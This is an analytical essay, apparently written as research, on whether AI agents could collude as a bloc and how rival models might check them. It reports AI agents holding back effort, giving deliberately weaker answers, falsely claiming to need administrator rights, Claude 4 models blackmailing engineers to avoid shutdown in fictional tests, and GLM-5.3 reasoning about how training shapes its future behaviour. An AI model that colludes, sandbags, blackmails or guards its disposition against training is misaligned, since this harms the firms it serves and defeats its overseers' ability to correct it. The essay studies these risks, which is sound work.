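Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Stored at one byte each, they take up 1.1 terabytes, which a fast office connection can download in two or three hours. Running the model is harder because all the parameters have to fit in the chips' memory. One chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so each working copy needs several expensive chips.

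Many American firms already run open-weight models from China. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also names Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, among these firms.

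These examples come from a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House of Representatives' select committee on China. The committees found that cost, customisation and performance close to that of the leading models drive the adoption.

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Sales figures therefore miss much of this use and may make a fringe of open-weight models look smaller than it is. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the daily volume of OpenAI's service for software developers in March. The comparison favors Fireworks, because its figure is several months newer and OpenAI's leaves out ChatGPT.

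Switching between models also takes time. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. If leaving a bloc's model took as long, a firm that waited until the terms got worse would be stuck with them for half a year. A firm that had already connected a second model could move its work much sooner, which would give the bloc more reason to treat it well.

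### Who has the chips?

Computing power is currently the tightest limit on how much outsiders can supply. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, so an outsider that suddenly needs more copies has to rent chips that others also want. The limit loosens considerably over a year. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, because there were more chips and each chip ran agents faster.

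The largest AI companies reserve computing capacity years ahead. Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion, some of it on computers that will become available only between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its commitments nearer $800 billion. Even so, Anthropic told investors that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors and could put their own needs first. A small outsider would have even less protection against this.

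Data centres also need land and electricity. To depend less on its suppliers, Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion over five years for data centres whose sites and power its partners will secure, a contract few newcomers could sign.

Chinese developers also have limited computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Their models can still restrain prices elsewhere, because buyers can run them on their own country's chips, as Airbnb does. Few earlier outsiders could separate developing a product from supplying it. Dutch rubber growers, for example, had to both plant the trees and supply the rubber.

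AI also differs from oil or sugar in that outsiders may be able to use the bloc's own production equipment, because the chips that run its agents could run an independent model instead. If humans own the data centre and the agents in it start holding back work, the owner can shut them down and load another model. Outside supply could then grow very quickly without new chips. But if the bloc consists of the companies that own the data centres, they have no reason to switch models.

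Moving a model to other chips can take some work. Anthropic spent years building the software that spreads its work over four types of chip. Ergo's fastest mode runs only on Amazon's own chips and is still a limited preview, according to Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026). That mode produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with a little over 400 for the standard service. A customer who downloads Ergo gets the same model without the faster mode's speed.

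### Learning from the incumbents

Newcomers can save much of the cost of research through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a leading model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, so newcomers have more to copy as the leading model improves.

The two House committees concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models depends on capabilities extracted from American ones. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

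It is less clear how much of the catching up depends on distillation. Cloutier and colleagues describe companies working out a leader's key advances and rebuilding them in their own models, with distillation helping further. The best test would be how far Chinese models fell behind if American companies stopped distillation, which they have not yet managed to do.

An outsider that depends on distillation needs the bloc's help. The bloc's owners could cut off accounts that send suspiciously many questions. The agents could also give poorer answers, for example by working at only nine-tenths of their ability, and a model trained on those answers would learn from the weaker work. Its developers can partly make up for this where a computer can check the answer, for instance by testing whether code runs, because the model can then improve by trial and error. A distilled model might also inherit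 its teacher's disposition towards other AIs, which would make it a poor outsider whatever its abilities.

### What a bloc could do about released weights

Unlike the Whiskey Trust, which could remove the machinery from a distillery it closed, a bloc that bought Moonshot could not remove Kimi from the computers of everyone who had downloaded it. It could only stop the next version, but that might be enough in the long run. If Moonshot stopped improving Kimi today and the leaders kept advancing, the model would be about 15 months behind them within a year. A bloc would therefore do better to buy the developers, though each purchase might attract new ones that also hoped to be bought.

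A price war would have a similarly limited effect. A company that runs open-weight models for others can stop when the price is too low, rent its chips to somebody else and start again later. The developer is easier to hurt, because it needs money for the next model. But many users of Chinese open-weight models pay the developers nothing, so low prices would reduce the developers' income only a little. The House committees attribute the models' spread partly to state policy and capital. Amazon can earn money from the computers that run Ergo, so it might even gain if AI models became cheaper and people used them more.

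Developers can also set tougher terms later. According to the House committees, giving away the weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, and its "monetization phase has begun". The versions people already downloaded limit how much developers can charge, since nobody would pay more for a new version than the improvement is worth. That limit weakens as the old versions become outdated.

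Governments may remove outsiders for reasons that have nothing to do with a bloc. The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, and want to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They cite national security, and may well be right. But if American buyers lost all access to Chinese models, the lag of the best open-weight model available to them would roughly double, from 93 days to 177.

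The bloc's most effective response would probably be to outbid outsiders for chips. Suppose outsiders can do each unit of work for 20 but have only enough chips for 30 units. As in the simplified shale market, the bloc's best price is 40 and it earns 900. If it rented enough of the chips to limit outsiders to 10 units, its best price would rise to 50 and its profit to 1,600. The chips for the other 20 units are worth 700 to the bloc but would earn the outsiders only 400, so the bloc can outbid them even if it leaves the chips idle.

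A bloc that wanted to stop outsiders from expanding would have to keep buying capacity as it was added. If capacity again grew 4.6-fold in a year, the bloc would have to take all the new capacity, which would be nearly four-fifths of the total at year's end. A bloc of agents without money or legal standing could not do this openly, though it might persuade the people who allocate the chips. Governments could make this harder by reserving some capacity for independent models.

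### When an older model is good enough

How well an outsider with a weaker model can hold down the bloc's prices depends on the task. Suppose a solved task is worth 100 to a buyer, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and an agent built on an open-weight model costs 20 per attempt. The bloc can then charge at most 20 plus the value of its higher success rate. The table calculates this limit for three of the tests Amazon reports, using the best open-weight model and the best proprietary model in each.

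| Test | Open-weight model solves | Proprietary model solves | Most the bloc can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9% | 71.3% | 13 |
| Amazon's own tasks | 65.4% | 85.3% | 40 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7% | 67.9% | 52 |

The bloc would have to charge less than the outsider in the coding test but could charge more than twice as much in the science test. If a solution were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the bloc could charge 342 for the science task, because the gap in reliability would be worth ten times as much. The same outsider can therefore restrain the bloc well in cheap, routine work but hardly at all in high-stakes work. Amazon's comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest proprietary model in Raschka's ranking, so some of the real gaps are probably larger.

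The outsider does better if the buyer can retry failed tasks. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 on Amazon's tasks. If Ergo's failures were random, two attempts would solve 88% of the tasks, slightly more than one attempt by Opus 5.5, at a fifth of the cost. In practice, a model often fails at the same task twice, and somebody has to notice that the first attempt was wrong. Retrying works best for jobs such as writing code with automatic tests, and worst for advice that only an expert could check.

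A large share of paid work may be routine enough for an older or smaller model. Mid-tier models provide 90% of the capability of the most expensive ones at a sixth of the cost, according to Martindale's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). For example, if the agents that summarize Airbnb's support calls began to demand more access or hold back effort, a model from last year could probably replace them.

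An older model helps much less when the buyer has an opponent. A bank that defends its network with a six-month-old model may lose to attackers who use the newest one, even if the older model would have done well against last year's attacks. Firms racing to find a drug or trade on news face the same problem. For them, the second-best model may be worth very little, and a bloc that controlled the strongest models could charge them most of the difference in value.

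For some work, people are still the most important outsiders. Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. While that remains true, a firm that dislikes the agents' terms can give such work to its staff, but it cannot copy an employee to meet a sudden increase in demand.

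## Would newly trained models join a bloc or compete with it?

A new model may join the bloc instead of competing with it, even if it is capable and its developer has found the chips to run it. Whether it joins depends on its disposition, meaning its stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as cooperating with other AIs or serving its user. People who have thought about this disagree on whether more models would make a bloc harder to maintain or just make it bigger.

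### Why variety might prevent collusion

The best-known case for the first view is in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An updated version of the argument, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each paired with its opposite.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors |
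| It works even if some refuse | It fails unless everyone takes part |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| Any two can communicate | Few and limited channels |
| Repeated dealings, visible actions | One-off decisions that others can't see |
| Everyone knows all of the above | Actors know little about their situation |

Drexler expects developers to choose most of the right-hand column anyway, for ordinary engineering reasons. Someone who wants reliable answers will ask several different systems to propose them and several others to look for flaws, and any one of those critics might expose a deception. Suppose twenty agents can deceive a firm only if all of them keep quiet, and each independently does so with 95% probability. The deception then stays hidden 36% of the time, or 8% of the time with fifty agents.

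This argument is about systems that answer questions, and only part of it applies to a bloc that supplies work. If a firm's agents all report that a job requires full administrator rights, one honest newcomer can show that the report is false by doing the job without those rights. But if the agents are holding back effort, an honest newcomer can take over only as much work as its chips allow, and the others can keep holding back on the rest. Agents that maintain the same software for months also deal with one another repeatedly and see each other's work, which puts them in the left-hand column.

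### Why different aims may not be enough

The usual reply to Drexler is that very capable systems will find a way to cooperate whenever they would all benefit, however cleverly humans have set things up. Their aims need not match. Suppose one agent wants computing time to prove theorems and another wants it to design proteins, and neither gets any while both work at full effort for the firm. If both hold back a tenth of their effort, each gets some time for its project. Two agents could fail to gain from such a deal only if their aims were exact opposites, so that whatever helped one harmed the other equally. A third agent with a different aim would be another partner in the deal.

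A deal also requires trust, and AI systems may be better than people at establishing it with each other. Each might predict how the others will reason and cooperate only with those it expects to cooperate in return. Humans cannot predict any of the systems that well, so they may be left out.

A defender of Drexler could reply that a model could make a deal with humans instead of with other agents. If a firm shuts down every agent it catches holding back but keeps the one that reported the others, then in a group of twenty, an agent that doubts even one of its partners has a reason to report first. This argument is more convincing for a large, varied group than for two agents in constant contact, since each agent in a pair has to trust only one other. It also assumes that the agents differ enough for one of them to report the rest.

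### How alike are the models?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

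In the first collection, coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points to how often two models agreed. Accuracy mattered far more. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 74% of their shared errors, compared with 60% for two average ones. In the second collection, high accuracy in both models added about 5 points, less than a shared company (7) or a shared base architecture (8).

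These figures overstate how similarly the models reason. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would converge on them too. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. These faulty questions would make up a larger share of better models' apparent errors, which could explain some of the effect of accuracy.

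This explanation does not easily fit a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A firm looking for an independent supplier could run the same comparison before taking a different company name as evidence of independence.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

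similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each get 90% of four-option questions right and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3%. If they instead agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46, where zero means no more agreement than chance and one means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which matches the other study. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so current ones are more alike if the trend has continued.

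A model that judges other models may give higher scores to those similar to it, which can look like loyalty. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 others' written answers to difficult questions, without showing them the correct answers. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right only 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. After adjusting for differences in accuracy, the researchers still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

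A bloc whose members rated each other favorably would produce the same pattern. But the pattern can also arise without favoritism, because a model judging without the correct answers has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will pass any mistake it would have made itself. Either way, the result is much the same for a firm that uses one model to check another's work.

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring a preference. It reported that language models favor text written by language models. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable additional preference for a model's own writing over that of other models. This preference therefore seems to extend across companies, as it would have to for their models to form an alliance. But a preference for other models' writing is very different from a preference that those models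 prosper.

### What likeness does to the number of independent suppliers

Even if models have no loyalty to one another, buyers gain less from having many suppliers when the models are alike. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and unrelated rankings, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% had none, roughly what five or six firms with unrelated rankings would produce. Some of the overlap is legitimate, because any sensible ranking will favor applicants who suit the job better.

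The same reasoning applies to dispositions. Suppose a newly trained model has a 30% chance of turning down a bloc's offer. If ten new models decide independently, the chance that at least one turns it down is about 97%. If they share a disposition and so all make the same choice, the chance stays at 30%, however many models there are.

Similarity between models can also protect people. If developers have all trained their models to serve users faithfully, and the training worked, the models will all refuse to collude, for similar reasons, and no bloc will form. Similarity makes it less likely that some models will join a bloc while others compete with it, so it matters a great deal which disposition the models share and where they get it.

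### What a new model inherits

A developer that trains a model on the bloc's answers may copy the bloc's other traits along with its skill. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025. For example, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the output, which never mentioned cats. When asked about its favorite animal, the student sometimes expressed enthusiasm for cats.

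The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. If a tendency to side with other AIs could spread the same way, a developer could read every line of its training data and find nothing wrong. The title of the 2026 study attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers might avoid the effect by training all of the model's parameters.

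The threat to outsiders also depends on whether hidden traits pass only between a teacher and a student that start from the same base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning. If so, the danger is mostly to rivals built from the same base model as the bloc's agents. A company such as Mistral, which trains its own models from scratch, would then have less to fear from hidden traits, even if it used some of the bloc's answers in training. Its models could still pick up traits that the answers show openly, just as a student model picks up its teacher's skills.

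Models can also end up alike without distillation, because developers start from much the same public text. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations, whereas in the tests Claude acted on its own with software tools. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what its original training text had taught it about how AIs behave, much of which probably came from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a different name.

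Other companies' models were presumably trained on the same stories. Safety training could easily miss a situation as unusual as an offer from other AIs to hold back work together, and a newcomer might then fall back on the same expectations as the bloc's members did. The blackmail tests put a single agent under pressure, so they don't show what those expectations are in this case.

### How far can trainers choose a model's disposition?

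A government or company that commissions a rival will want to train it to refuse such offers. Kutasov and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how well this kind of training works. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each version blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three fictional dilemmas. The table gives the average rates, with the amount of training text in tokens.

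| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The first kind of training had a surprisingly small effect, given that every example showed the right behavior in a situation much like the test. The examples worked much better when they included reasons. The advice worked as well as the largest set of examples and used a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in it only talked to users and never faced a temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement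 of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That is a large improvement, given that the training text did not resemble the test at all, but a model that still blackmails people about a fifth of the time would be a poor check on a bloc.

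A low score on a test can also mislead the buyer. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a developer that trained a new model to refuse a few standard offers of collusion might get a model that refuses only those offers.

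Developers may be able to build a rival with values independent of the bloc's by training it on the reasons for its intended behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how they should behave before giving them the usual examples of good behavior. Two models that got different documents but identical examples could end up with different values, which weakens the argument that similar training methods must produce similar aims.

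Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warns that developers may become less able to spot problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer could then have trouble confirming which disposition its training had produced.

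Training becomes harder still if the model takes it into account. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally does so in tests that don't mention training or future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). According to their paper, the model reasons that developers may train on its output, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes considers what kind of agent it wants to be in future and acts accordingly.

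In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seems to protect goals that it believes its developers want. A model that already leaned towards a bloc could use the same reasoning to keep that disposition by behaving independently during training. They don't claim that GLM-5.3 does this. Their best guess is that the habit of protecting goals grew out of the model's efforts to work out what training would reward. If so, other developers who rely heavily on rewards may produce the same habit, whatever disposition they intend.

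### Does likeness lead to joining?

Even a copy of the bloc's members might stay out. In the version of the running example where each agent can make up to 10 units, a newcomer identical to the bloc's nine members would earn 125 by joining, the same as each of them. It would earn 225 by staying out, leaving them with 112.5 each. For AI agents, these earnings stand for whatever they get out of the humans they work for.

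If each agent pursues only its own earnings and predicts that the nine will stay in the bloc, the copy will stay out. It has the same aim as the members, but it competes with them because each seeks earnings for itself.

The answer changes if the agents all want the group's total earnings to be as large as possible. A newcomer will then join, because joining raises the total from 1,237.5 to 1,250. But the newcomer loses 100 by joining, while the other nine gain 112.5 between them, so in this market it will join only if it cares about their earnings at least 89% as much as its own.

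A selfish copy might also join because it expects the others to reason as it does. If it decides to stay out, it may conclude that the nine members, facing a similar choice, will leave the bloc too. All ten would then compete, the price would fall to 10, and nobody would earn anything.

| The newcomer's view | Value to it of joining | Value to it of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own earnings matter, and the nine will stick together | 125 | 225 |
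| The total earnings of all ten matter | 1,250 | 1,237.5 |
| Only its own earnings matter, and the nine will choose as it does | 125 | 0 |

A new model doesn't need to be certain that the nine will choose as it does. Suppose it assigns a probability *q* to this and otherwise expects them to keep the bloc together. Staying out is then worth (1 − *q*) × 225, so joining is better once *q* exceeds 44%. We can't use the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found as an estimate of *q*, because it measures shared errors on exam questions and is only weak evidence of shared choices.

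Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound. According to causal decision theory, an agent should count only what its choice brings about. On this view, the newcomer should stay out and take the extra 100, because its choice does not change what the nine do. Evidential decision theory lets the agent treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, which makes joining attractive. A developer might therefore care which way of reasoning its model has picked up.

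There is little evidence that today's models share an aim that would lead them to join a bloc. A shared taste in writing is weak evidence of one. The market experiments can't show whether they do, because the experimenters told each seller to pursue its own profit, and sellers can collude for profit without caring about each other. Cahyono's code-review experiment gives some evidence against a shared aim. After the rewards had stopped, a fresh copy of the same model never joined in its partner's collusion, so being identical was not enough to make it collude.

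There is even less evidence that models reason about their copies. GLM-5.3 comes closest, since it sometimes considers how its decision will affect later models' behavior. But it is reasoning about a causal effect of its own action on its successors, through training. The newcomer would have to treat agents that decide separately, and that it cannot influence, as if they were bound to follow its choice. Researchers could test for this directly and fairly easily by offering a model 225 outside a bloc or 125 inside it, telling it in half the runs that the members are copies of itself, and checking whether it joins more often in those runs.
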